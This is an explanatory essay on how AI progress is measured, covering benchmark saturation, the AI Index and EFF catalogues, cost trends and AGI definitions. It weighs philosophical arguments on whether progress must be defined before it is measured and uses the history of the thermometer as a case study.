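# How to measure progress in AI, and whether progress must be defined first

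## What people measure when they measure AI progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do what people do by thinking, such as understanding a sentence, recognising a face or proving a theorem. People have tried to judge its progress for as long as the field has existed. Attendees at the Dartmouth conference in the 1950s, where AI got its name, answered a poll about how the work would go, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020). Now legislators want to judge progress too, to decide which systems need rules, and so do buyers, to decide which one to pay for. Both have plenty of numbers to consult, but these measure rather different things.

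### Benchmarks and how they wear out

Most measurements of AI progress come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. ImageNet, for example, is a collection of labelled photographs, and a system's score is the share it identifies correctly. GPQA Diamond works the same way with graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench Verified with bugs in real software that the system has to fix. Because the tasks stay the same, researchers can plot scores from different years on one chart. They often add a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks.

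Sooner or later most benchmarks saturate: the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer tells them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this idea into a formula and applied it to 60 benchmarks for language models. They take the scores of the five best systems, from $s_1$ down to $s_5$, and ask whether the gap between first and fifth is larger than chance would produce. The chance part is the standard error of the gap:

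$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n_{\text{eff}}} + \frac{s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the square root of the number of test questions, which keeps a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the comparison. $R$ is the gap divided by the standard error, and the saturation index is $\exp(-R^2)$. The index runs from 0, where the leaders are easy to tell apart, to 1, where they are level.

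Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, the best system scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 94%. Then $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 100, the standard error is about 3.2 percentage points, $R$ is about 0.31 and the index is 0.91, which Akhtar and colleagues class as very high. If the fifth-best system scored 80%, the index would be close to zero.

Without the square root, all 10,000 questions would count in the formula, and the same one-point gap would give an index near zero, moving the benchmark from the most saturated class to the least. When Akhtar and colleagues tested the effect of this choice, the order of the 60 benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five classes. Their headline count of 29 saturated benchmarks out of 60 is therefore best read as "many". Their finding that older benchmarks tend to be more saturated is more reliable,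 because it depends on the order. They also found that keeping test questions secret made little difference to saturation, though only 4 of the 60 benchmarks kept them secret.

A high index can also mean that the top five systems are all stuck at 30%. Akhtar and colleagues call that stagnation, and reserve "saturation" for cases where scores are also close to the highest that the benchmark allows. Systems can reach the human baseline without saturating a benchmark, since two systems can both beat people and still have clearly different scores. Saturation is not bad in itself, because if the benchmark was good, it means that AI can now do the task.

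The AI Index, a yearly report from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives two different accounts of how long benchmarks stay useful. Its chapter *Technical Performance* (2026) says in one place that tests meant to stay hard for years saturate in months, and in another that harder tests often stay useful for a few years. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions written to be hard for AI, the best systems gained 30 percentage points in one year.

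### Artificial general intelligence

A benchmark covers one kind of task, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across the whole range of mental abilities. The exact definition of AGI is disputed, and researchers have proposed several with scores attached.

AGI is hard to judge from a set of benchmark scores because it implies ability across a range of tasks, and an average score can hide large differences between them. In 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Yet Stanford HAI reported in spring 2026 that the best model on a test of reading analog clocks got 50.1% right, compared with 90.1% for people.

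Progress in chess is easier to measure because players have an accepted rating scale, and for most of the twentieth century the human world champion was an obvious target. In the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would pass Garry Kasparov in 1997. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who describe this prediction, add that in 2020 no comparable metric existed for progress toward human-level machine intelligence.

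### Two catalogues from 2017

In 2017 two groups set out to collect the evidence in one place. The Stanford computer scientist Yoav Shoham conceived one of them, the AI Index. "We are flying blind in our discussions", he told Stanford News in *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*, and he wanted a factual measuring stick. In *Towards the AI Index* he asked which areas were progressing, how fast, and whether AI would improve people's lives.

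*The 2017 AI Index Report* (Stanford HAI, 2017), the first edition, divides its data into "how much" and "how good". The "how much" data measure activity, including papers published, students enrolled in AI courses, conference attendance and investment in start-ups. The "how good" data are scores on narrow tasks, such as understanding images or proving theorems. The report also tries out a "Vibrancy Index", which combines trends from universities and industry into one figure for the liveliness of the field. It includes experts' comments on the data and on what the data leave out.

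General intelligence was conspicuously missing. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist and one of the invited experts, attributed this to the lack of an obvious way to measure progress toward it. Barbara Grosz of Harvard called for adding measures of how AI systems affect people's lives. Her request is in some ways harder to meet, because no improvement in test scores could satisfy it.

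The other project came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group. At the launch, EFF asked about "the ratio of hype to real progress" and said it wanted to know which kinds of AI it should start treating as legal, political and safety issues. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) sorted the evidence into three levels. A problem is an important category of task, such as image classification. A metric is one way of measuring progress on that problem, usually a test dataset. A measurement is a particular program's score on the metric at a particular date. The project could also list problems that had no metric yet, so that readers would see what was missing from the record.

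Eckersley and Nasser also tagged some problems by comparison with people, a standard they called "very arbitrary" but familiar. They used "agi" for tasks that "most capable humans" can do, "super" for tasks that take the very best humans or a human organisation, and "verysuper" for tasks beyond both. This gave them a working definition of AGI, but such a definition can easily miss generality, because a separate program for each task would not add up to one general system. They listed that as its own problem, "Solve all other solved problems in this document, with a single system", and marked it unsolved in 2017.

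The EFF catalogue has not been updated since 2017, according to a notice at the top. Some of its data was reused in Papers with Code, a website that began in 2018 and tracked the best published result on each benchmark. The site's open code collection, *sota extractor*, includes a program for importing EFF's tables. Papers with Code disappeared in mid-2025, and its historical benchmark tables cannot be fully recovered, according to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026). Such losses matter because measuring how much AI has improved since 2018 requires the scores from 2018. An engineer at the AI company Hugging Face launched a successor in May 2026, which had about 3,000 results after its first week, according to *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026).

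The AI Index has grown. Its ninth edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), has nine chapters and more than 380 pages. It still covers papers, investment and benchmarks, with many benchmark results now plotted as a percentage of a human baseline. It also partly meets Grosz's request, with estimates of AI's value to consumers and chapters on medicine, education and public opinion.

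### Four things called progress

Put the two catalogues side by side and "progress" turns out to cover at least four things:

1. More activity: more money, papers, people and products.
2. Higher ability: systems can do tasks that earlier systems could not.
3. The same ability at lower cost.
4. More benefit to people.

The things people measure often rise together, so it is easy to use one in place of another. But activity is an input to AI, and even as an input it is hard to count. Ray Perrault, who helped create the AI Index, gave the example of self-driving cars in an interview with Stanford HAI. AI is a small share of what such a car costs to build, so it is unclear how much of the investment should count as investment in AI. He also pointed out that people who want more government funding have a motive to pick figures that make current spending look low. Different counts of activity can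 also move in opposite directions. In 2025, the resources going into AI grew while developers released fewer notable models than the year before, yet benchmark scores still rose.

Whether AI is getting cheaper depends on whether ability is held fixed. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates what it cost to run well-known benchmarks on different language models between April 2024 and November 2025. For each model, it multiplies the number of tokens (the chunks of text the model reads and writes) by the going price per token. The price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. Over the same period, the price of running the best models available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because those models were bigger and wrote out far more reasoning before they answered.

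Gundlach and colleagues then estimated the trend in scores over time twice, once ignoring cost and once holding it fixed, to see how much of the rise in scores went along with the rise in spending. On GPQA Diamond, the trend was only about half as steep with cost held fixed. A chart of the best GPQA scores by year therefore partly reflects higher spending per question, though this association does not prove that the extra spending caused half of the improvement. Spending mattered much less on the mathematics and software benchmarks, though the software result comes from only 19 models.

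Jack Clark, another of the Index's creators, had raised the general point earlier, in the same interview as Perrault. He imagined one useful system that takes enough energy to boil the ocean and another, only "kind of useful", that runs on a triple-A battery. The first system ranks higher by ability, but whether it represents more progress depends on what the person asking wants from AI.

Benefit is the hardest of the four to measure. Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers by early 2026. It also cites studies in which AI raised productivity by 14% to 26% in customer support and software development, with weaker or even negative effects in work that takes more judgment. Employment among American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% from 2024. That doesn't show that AI took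 their jobs, but it raises the question of whose benefit the total should include. Good evidence is also scarce where it would matter most, as in medicine. A review of more than 500 studies of medical AI found that nearly half relied on exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data, so most of that research measured some form of ability rather than benefit to patients.

### Hornigold's two claims

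More data would not settle which of these things should be called AI progress. When the EFF catalogue was new, a contributor told openDemocracy, in *Gains from AI could mean humans live for leisure*, that there was or soon would be plenty of data, but that people lacked a good framework for thinking about AI progress. Without one, they could not agree on how much progress at Atari games should count, for instance, or on how fast AI was advancing.

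Thomas Hornigold made a related complaint in a 2018 article about the first AI Index. He compared AI development to a race that we run without knowing the route or the distance, and wrote that measuring progress "starts with defining progress". These claims are separate, so someone who rejects the comparison to a race may still want a definition before any measuring begins.

Even if we accept Hornigold's comparison of AI progress to a race, we could measure three different things. The distance covered is the improvement since a stated starting point. The rate of progress is that improvement per unit of time. Measuring the distance remaining also requires an endpoint, such as matching a skilled adult at every mental task.

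## The argument that progress must be defined first

Hornigold's claim that measuring progress starts with defining it sounds like common sense. It also has a respectable argument behind it, which runs like this:

1. Progress is change for the better, or change toward a goal.
2. Nobody can know whether a change counts as progress without knowing the goal.
3. If people choose a measure without knowing the goal, it will track something other than progress.
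4. So people must define progress before they can measure it.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The premises are about knowing the goal, but the conclusion is about defining it, and people know many things they can't define. Most people can tell a funny joke from a dull one but would struggle to say what makes it funny. The argument also needs the premise that knowing what something is requires being able to define it. Philosophers have long debated this assumption, mostly in connection with Plato.

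### Chollet's version

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, applied this reasoning to the history of AI in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Researchers set out in the 1950s to build machines with intelligence comparable to people's. By 2019 they had built systems that did extremely well at particular tasks but needed a lot of data and failed in situations slightly different from those in their training. Chollet suggested that this was because researchers had managed to define their goal precisely enough to measure progress only for narrow tasks.

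Chollet wanted a definition that would work like the objective function in an optimisation problem, which is the quantity to make as large as possible. A dictionary definition helps people check that they are talking about the same thing but gives them nothing to measure. A useful definition would also help researchers notice a promising approach before it had any practical use. The Turing test, in which a human judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, doesn't meet this standard in his view, because it relies on judges who have no clear definition either.

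Chollet also argued that researchers who don't state a definition of intelligence end up relying on an unstated one, and he blamed this for the field's long fascination with beating people at board games and video games. He proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had, and he built the ARC puzzles on that definition.

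The history fits Chollet's explanation, but it also fits a simpler one. Narrow tasks are easier both to define and to solve, so clear goals and success would go together even if defining the goal contributed nothing. Events since 2019 favour the simpler explanation. Developers have built single language models that can answer graduate-level science questions, fix bugs in real software and do contest mathematics, all without an agreed definition of general intelligence.

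Chollet's reply is that, with enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers can raise a system's skill at a task to almost any level while it remains poor at learning new ones. On this view, the new models are far more skilled, but nobody can say how much more intelligent they are without defining intelligence. That may well be right, but in giving this reply he grants that people could see and measure the gain in skill without the definition.

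### Getting better and getting closer

The argument's first premise conflates change for the better with change toward a goal. Finnur Dellsén's *Scientific Progress* distinguishes them with two examples. Sharpening a knife improves it, although the knife has no goals. Or suppose a friend is trying to ruin their own health, and you hide their cigarettes, bring them good food and take them for walks. If their health improves, it makes sense to say that they have made progress with their health, even though they have moved away from their own goal.

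In another sense, the friend makes progress when their health gets worse, because that is what they wanted. Dellsén calls this "internal-aim progress" and accepts that people sometimes talk this way, for instance about an army advancing in a war they oppose. He thinks it is the wrong thing to look for when deciding which research deserves public money. The distinction also applies to AI companies, some of which officially aim to build AGI. A company could get steadily closer to that aim without necessarily improving anything for anyone else.

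Ilkka Niiniluoto's *Scientific Progress* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls progress "goal-relative" but allows for goals that have no endpoint. Someone who wants to travel as far as possible from Helsinki measures success by the distance from Helsinki. Someone who wants to become an ever better pianist can compare this year's playing with last year's without needing an ideal "Perfect Pianist". Someone who wants to reach San Francisco has to measure the distance still to go, because the distance travelled determines it only if there is a single route.

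Dellsén and Niiniluoto disagree less than it seems, because the pianist's "goal" is just a respect in which to improve. Both accept that progress, unlike mere change, is improvement by some standard. The first premise therefore holds if it means only that progress is improvement in some respect. Calling something progress is still partly a value judgement, since somebody has to decide that the respect matters. But the second premise requires a destination, which is much more than a standard of improvement.

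### Recognising cases without a definition

In a 1966 paper on Plato's *Euthyphro*, the philosopher Peter Geach accused Socrates of a mistake he called the "Socratic fallacy". David Wolfsdorf quotes the accusation at length in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge* (2020). Geach took Socrates to believe that you can't know you are applying a term correctly unless you can give a general criterion for it, and that it is no use trying to reach the term's meaning through examples. If both were true, an inquirer couldn't begin, because no example could be trusted without the definition, and examples couldn't lead to the definition.

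Geach responded, "We know heaps of things without being able to define the terms", and added that a set of examples may be more useful than a formal definition. Geach's point applies to much of AI measurement. Nobody had to define intelligence, or even chess skill, to see that the programs of the 1990s played better chess than those of the 1960s. A model that reads 90% of clocks correctly is better at reading clocks than one that reads 50% correctly, whatever general intelligence turns out to be.

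However, Geach thought that a discussion is futile unless the parties agree, at least broadly, on either examples of the thing or a criterion for it, because otherwise they can't even tell whether they mean the same thing by the word.

People easily meet Geach's condition for "better at chess", but often don't for "more intelligent". Chollet quotes the writer Pamela McCorduck, who noticed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics replied "that's not thinking". McCorduck thought the critics kept changing their standard, but Chollet thinks they had a point. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used general intelligence to learn it. That makes chess good evidence of intelligence in people, but a machine may have reached the same standard in some other way. Our sense of which cases count as intelligent comes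 from experience with people, and it is least reliable for the systems whose progress we want to judge.

One common reply on Socrates' behalf, that people can recognise ordinary cases without a definition but need one for controversial cases, fits this situation well. Wolfsdorf reports this reply but doesn't accept it as a reading of Plato. Euthyphro, for example, is prosecuting his own father over an unusual homicide, and common examples of unholy acts won't settle whether this was one.

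William Prior (1998), in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, defends Socrates differently. He argues that for Plato, to know something is to be able to explain it. You therefore can't *know* that an example is genuine until you have a general account, but you can still use the example in the meantime. Read this way, the Socratic principle is harmless, but it also gives no reason to delay measurement until there is a definition. Measurement only requires judgements that are usually right, with an explanation needed when someone challenges the result.

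### Progress from a starting point

Thomas Kuhn went further than Geach and doubted that progress needs a destination. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he describes science as developing from primitive beginnings without moving toward any goal. He compares it to evolution. The well-known theories of evolution before Darwin held that it followed a plan, and many people found the hardest part of Darwin's theory to accept was that natural selection could produce an eye or a hand without one. Kuhn thought that scientific knowledge could likewise become more detailed and refined without approaching a final true account of nature.

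Kuhn still believed that science makes progress. In a 1969 postscript, he imagined showing an uncommitted observer two theories from the same line of descent and asking which came later. He thought the observer could tell from things like the accuracy of the predictions and the number of problems solved. The same is probably true of language models. An outsider who tried a variety of tasks on two unlabelled models built three years apart would rarely have trouble picking the newer one.

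Kuhn also thought definitions achieve little. People repeatedly dispute whether fields such as psychology are sciences, and argue passionately over the definition of "science". He suggested that these disputes end when the field agrees about its past and present accomplishments, and that finding a definition has little to do with it. Economists argue less than some other social scientists about whether their field is a science, and Kuhn asked whether this was because they know what science is or because they agree about economics.

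Several later philosophers share his general approach. In a lecture announced by Temple University, Philip Kitcher distinguishes progress toward a goal from "pragmatic" progress, which means solving some of the problems you have now. Kabir Bakshi, in *On Scientific Progress*, proposes judging a development by the difference it makes to the current state of science. Rahel Jaeggi (2025), in *Précis*, also takes a problem-solving view of social progress, but insists that the concept is still normative. The EFF's 2017 catalogue, which listed problems, was close to this approach.

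The best reply draws on Kuhn's own history. For centuries, he writes, people thought painting made cumulative progress. Painters aimed to represent nature, and critics such as Pliny and Vasari recorded the inventions, from foreshortening to the handling of light and shade, that made representation more and more perfect. Once painters gave up that goal, cumulative progress in painting seemed less obvious. So measuring progress from a past starting point still requires agreement on what people are trying to do better. For science, Kuhn's standard was the ability to solve puzzles.

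Kuhn also had in mind scientists in a mature field, who write for colleagues who share their standards and can largely ignore everyone else. AI researchers cannot, because legislators, buyers and patients all want to know how AI is progressing and have no reason to accept the researchers' list of the puzzles that matter. Kuhn conceded that even in science, the winners of a revolution will always call the result progress, and students then learn the winners' version. Measuring from a fixed starting point offers some protection against this, but only if people keep the old tasks and test new systems on them, because otherwise nobody will notice what the new systems can no longer do.

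Niiniluoto's compromise is that real progress in science depends on how far we are from what we want to know, but we have to estimate it by looking backward, because we don't yet know what we are looking for. Anyone who measures AI can accept this without deciding whether progress has an end goal.

### Comparing two options without an ideal

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made a related point about justice. John Rawls had set out principles for a perfectly just society. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen replied that a person choosing between two policies doesn't need to know what the perfect society looks like. As Emmanuelle Bénicourt's *Unlocatable Justice* (2010) reports, he argued that knowing Everest is the highest mountain in the world doesn't help anyone compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley. Frances Kamm's *Sen on Justice and Rights* cites another example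 from the same book, that a person can judge a particular Picasso worse than a particular Van Gogh without knowing what the perfect picture would be.

Sen added that a description of perfect justice isn't enough by itself to rank two societies that fall short of it in different ways. The same problem arises in AI, where people who call for a definition of AGI often expect it to come with a way to measure progress. Suppose everyone accepted "matches a skilled adult at every mental task" as the endpoint. If one system matched skilled adults at mathematics but failed at planning a week's work, and another did the reverse, we couldn't tell from the endpoint alone which was closer to it.

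Bénicourt makes a good objection to the mountain example, which is that everybody knows to compare mountains by height, whereas people arguing about justice also dispute which standard to use. Sen's argument therefore removes the need for an ideal but not for a standard. Dellsén's examples led to the same conclusion.

What should people do if they have several standards and can't agree how to weigh them? Sen's answer is to keep whatever the different rankings have in common. System B counts as better than system A if it does at least as well on every standard and better on at least one:

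$$B \succ A \quad \text{if} \quad s_k(B) \ge s_k(A) \text{ for every } k, \text{ and } s_k(B) > s_k(A) \text{ for some } k$$

Here $s_k$ is the score on standard $k$, with higher scores always better. If each system wins on some standard, the pair stays unranked.

Suppose we compare three models by ability and cost. A 2024 model scores 60% on a benchmark and costs $10 to run. A small 2026 model also scores 60% but costs $1, and a large 2026 model scores 90% but costs $50. The small model ranks above the 2024 model because it is equally able and cheaper. The large model is more able but also more expensive than either of the others, so two of the three pairs have no ranking. These figures are invented, but Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern. Jack Clark's ocean-boiling and battery-powered systems also form an unranked pair.

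More standards make the problem worse. If $m$ standards were completely unrelated to each other, with no ties, the chance that one of two systems wins on all of them would be

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^m = 2^{1-m}$$

With two standards, half of all pairs would have a ranking. With five it would be about 6%, and with ten about 0.2%. In practice, AI systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so people can rank many more pairs than this. But when standards conflict, as ability and low cost often do, people can rank fewer than this.

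How much the missing rankings matter depends on the question. The three models above are enough to show that things have improved since 2024, because anyone who was happy with the old model can now get the same ability for a tenth of the price. But to say how much things have improved, or which of the two new models is more advanced, someone has to decide what extra ability is worth.

In *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice?*, Laura Valentini raises a different objection. She says the comparisons Sen finds easy are so easy that they need no theory. For example, a society that arbitrarily arrests people is less just than an otherwise identical one that doesn't. People want a theory for the hard cases, such as whether arbitrary arrests are worse than widespread poverty. She adds that a full theory can help with comparisons if it ranks its principles by priority, as Rawls's does with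 basic liberties. She also thinks an account of perfect justice has a practical use, because people would like to know when their society is fully just, if that is possible, so that they can stop trying to change it.

*Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, adds that people also need principles to answer someone who denies that an injustice exists. The parallel in AI is the critic who says "that's not thinking". This critic already agrees that the score is high, so pointing to another high score won't persuade them.

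I think these replies show that Sen is right about easy comparisons and about the ideal, but that hard comparisons need something more, though not necessarily a full definition.

### What a badly chosen measure tracks

Many cases support the third premise, that a measure chosen without knowledge of the goal will track something else. Chollet gives the example of Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the model that scores best on a set problem. The winning models are often too specialised for the contest to be used on the real problem behind it. He argues more generally that people who optimise for one number take shortcuts with everything it leaves out.

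But the Kaggle teams had a precise goal, since the contest rules set out how to calculate the score. Precision didn't help, because the score no longer reflected how well they solved the real problem. The score lacked construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. A definition can even hide this problem. The psychologist Edwin Boring remarked in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test, and anyone who adopts that as a definition can never find that an intelligence test measures the wrong thing.

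People can also recognise a bad measure without defining progress. Bakshi notes that the most cited scientific paper, which describes a way to measure the amount of protein in a solution, has about 85 times as many citations as Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity. Bakshi doesn't conclude that it represents 85 times as much progress, and hardly anyone would. Philosophers still disagree about whether scientific progress consists in more knowledge, truth or understanding, but they can reject the citation count because they all recognise special relativity as a major advance.

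So the premise is too strong. A measure chosen without a clear goal *may* track the wrong thing, but people can often find out by checking it against cases they are sure of. This check works less well when they are unsure of the cases, as they are with intelligence.

### Whose definition?

It may not be possible to define general intelligence in a way that everybody accepts. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone cruel, for example, describes how they behave and also condemns it. Calling behaviour intelligent is partly saying that it is good behaviour of a certain kind, so people with different values will disagree about which behaviour counts as intelligent.

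They find such choices throughout the existing definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves out work that nobody pays for. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, proposed a test in which a machine must walk into an average American home and make coffee. Other definitions exclude physical tasks altogether. A language model without a body could meet one of those definitions but would have no chance of passing Wozniak's test. No experiment could show which definition is correct, because the disagreement is about which abilities matter.

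This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to wait for consensus before measuring, but consensus may still be possible. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give health as another thick concept, and doctors who would define health differently still agree that a patient whose broken leg has healed is better off. Sen makes the same point about people who disagree over income tax but agree that famine and slavery should end. Bénicourt replies that nothing guarantees such agreement, and she is right, but that only means people have to check how far it extends.

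The objection also applies to people who prefer not to define intelligence. Whoever picks the tasks for a benchmark has already decided which abilities count. Leaving "intelligence" undefined hides that decision, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want people to make it openly.

### Four strengths of "defined"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "defined", which can ask for very different amounts of work:

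| Strength | What people have to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full definition | A rule that decides every case | A complete account of what general intelligence is |
| Working definition | A provisional rule, which they will revise as results come in | EFF's "agi" tag, for tasks that most capable humans can do |
| Agreed examples | Some changes that all parties count as improvements | Reading more clocks correctly |
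| Stated purpose | What they want the measurement for | Choosing software to fix bugs without supervision |

A purpose can sometimes be enough to choose a measure. Chollet grants that skill at a task is the right thing to measure if handling that task is all you want from the system. A company that wants its bugs fixed can compare two systems on a sample of its own bugs without any view about intelligence. But the purpose has to be specific enough to rule out some measures, and "finding out how AI is progressing" is too broad to do that. If the purpose is to decide which systems need safety rules, a count of research papers won't help, and it might make sense to focus on a single dangerous ability in a system that is mediocre at everything else.

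People measuring progress need agreed examples when the result has to convince others, and a working definition when those examples run out or conflict. They need a full definition only if they want a verdict on every possible case. A working definition is enough even for measuring how far AI still has to go, because it can supply an endpoint, though the answer may change whenever someone revises the definition.

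Defining progress is also different from agreeing on what it is. One person can quickly write a definition, then measure progress by it and publish the results, and readers who dislike the definition can still learn from the numbers. Agreement takes other people, and it can exist without any definition, as among chess players who accept the same rating scale. Geach's condition concerns agreement, since it applies when two people are arguing about whether AI has progressed, and they can satisfy it with examples alone.

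The argument supports only a weaker claim than Hornigold's words suggest. Before measuring progress, people have to say in what respect a change would be an improvement and why they want to measure it. If they want to persuade doubters, they also need some examples that the doubters accept. They can work out the rest of the definition later, with help from the measurements, much as people used thermometers long before physicists had a satisfactory definition of temperature.

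## How temperature was measured before it was defined

Most of what philosophers say about early thermometers comes from *Inventing Temperature* (2004) by Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science. Chang asks how anyone could tell a good thermometer from a bad one before there was a good one to compare it with. An employee of METR, an AI evaluation organisation, ran a book club on it there and wrote about it in a blog post, *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties*.

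### The circularity

A thermometer shows the height of a column of liquid, and the user has to infer the temperature from it. If $h$ is the height and $T$ the temperature, the inference needs a law connecting them:

$$T = f(h)$$

To test a proposed law for the liquid in a thermometer, someone would have to put the thermometer in things whose temperatures they already knew and check whether its readings were correct. But to know those temperatures they would need another thermometer, which they could trust only if they knew the law for the liquid inside it. Chang calls this the "problem of nomic measurement" ("nomic" means "to do with laws"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that appealing to a theory of heat doesn't help, because nobody can apply the theory to actual objects without first choosing a thermometer.

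### From felt heat to Kelvin's definition

People started with touch, which gives a rough order from cold to hot. It isn't very reliable. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second. But touch is good enough to tell boiling water from ice.

People next used thermoscopes, instruments that show which of two things is hotter but not by how much. Thermoscopes mostly agreed with touch, which gave people reason to trust them over touch when the two disagreed, as with the lukewarm water. Some instruments had degrees marked on them, but the marks meant little. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU course notes, quotes the astronomer Edmond Halley, who complained in 1693 that the instruments followed standards "kept by each particular Workman, without any agreement".

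To compare instruments from different workshops, people needed fixed points, meaning events that always happen at the same temperature. A thermoscope was enough to test whether the boiling of water is such an event, without a proper thermometer, because people only had to check whether the liquid stopped at the same mark every time.

The boiling point of water was not at first a reliable fixed point for thermometers. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes how the Royal Society set up a committee on the problem in 1776, when the boiling points marked on even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Air pressure was one known cause. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, found that dissolved air was another. He spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out, and the water then reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively.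 Steam from boiling water, in a suitable vessel at standard pressure, proved a more reliable standard. Chang says that fixed points like this have to be "manufactured", meaning that people have to find and maintain the conditions under which the temperature stays the same.

With two fixed points, a maker could mark 0 at freezing and 100 at boiling and divide the space between them evenly:

$$T = 100 \times \frac{h - h_0}{h_{100} - h_0}$$

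Here $h_0$ and $h_{100}$ are the heights of the column at the two fixed points. The formula assumes that the liquid expands evenly, and different liquids can't all do so. Chang gives figures for three thermometers made this way, which course notes from NYU reproduce. Each row shows their readings in the same surroundings:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
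| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three thermometers put the five situations in the same order. But the situation in the middle row is halfway between freezing and boiling on the mercury thermometer, and only about a quarter of the way on the water thermometer.

De Luc tried to find the right liquid for thermometers by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 degrees should give water at 50, so the best liquid would be the one whose thermometer read 50. One reader of the METR employee's post proposed much the same method in the comments, with 99 parts of freezing water to one part of boiling water. Another commenter pointed out that a given amount of heat might not warm cold water and hot water by the same number of degrees, which can't be checked without a thermometer.

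In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when he varied their construction, a more modest question than which substance measured temperature correctly. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures. Air thermometers, which use the expansion of air, stayed within about 0.3°C of each other even when he changed the density of the air.

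Regnault's test avoids the circularity because it compares readings only with other readings. It assumes that a thing has just one temperature at a time, so if two thermometers in the same bath disagree, at least one must be wrong. But the test can't show that a thermometer is right, since thermometers that agree may all be wrong in the same way. Regnault had a good reason to prefer air to mercury, but he couldn't prove that air expands evenly. His comparisons also stopped at about 340°C, according to NYU's notes.

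William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, finally defined temperature without mentioning any particular substance. He based his first version on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines and revised it after James Joule's work on energy. The revised definition imagines a perfectly reversible engine that takes heat $Q_1$ from a hot body, turns some of it into work and passes the remaining heat $Q_2$ to a cold body. The ratio of the two temperatures is the ratio of the two amounts of heat:

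$$\frac{T_1}{T_2} = \frac{Q_1}{Q_2}$$

If an ideal heat engine takes in 400 units of heat from a hot body and passes on 300 to a cold one, the hot body's temperature is four-thirds of the cold body's, as with 400 and 300 kelvin. Nobody can build such an engine, so Joule and Thomson did experiments, for which they had to use ordinary thermometers, to work out how far real gases depart from ideal behaviour. They then used the results to correct gas thermometers.

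### Epistemic iteration

Chang calls this kind of progress "epistemic iteration". Researchers start from inherited knowledge and methods, without being certain of them, and use the results they get to correct that starting point. To measure the freezing point of mercury, for example, Henry Cavendish had to assume that mercury contracts regularly down to that point. Later, Claude Pouillet measured the same point with an air thermometer, an electrical one and several alcohol ones. None was beyond doubt, but their results converged on about −40°C, which made each instrument more credible.

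According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers can't settle what a quantity is separately from what counts as measuring it, so they improve both answers together. On this account, Hornigold's claim that measuring starts with defining is wrong, and so is the opposite claim that measurement comes first. Early thermometer makers had no theory of temperature, but they could start from the agreed fact that fire is hotter than snow.

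Chang's account relies heavily on agreement between methods, which can seem like deciding by majority vote. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. His critics thought his figures were far too high and used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. Chang, quoted in the NYU notes, says the critics' methods were all as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

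*on inventing temperature and the realness of properties* argues that when instruments that work in different ways give matching results, the most likely explanation is that a single property affects all of them. Such agreement is evidence, not proof, and it is stronger when the instruments differ more in design and agree over a wider range. (The author credits this qualification to Claude Opus 4.5, a language model that reviewed the post.) Agreement between shrinking clay and cooling times is therefore much stronger evidence than agreement between two copies of Wedgwood's gauge.

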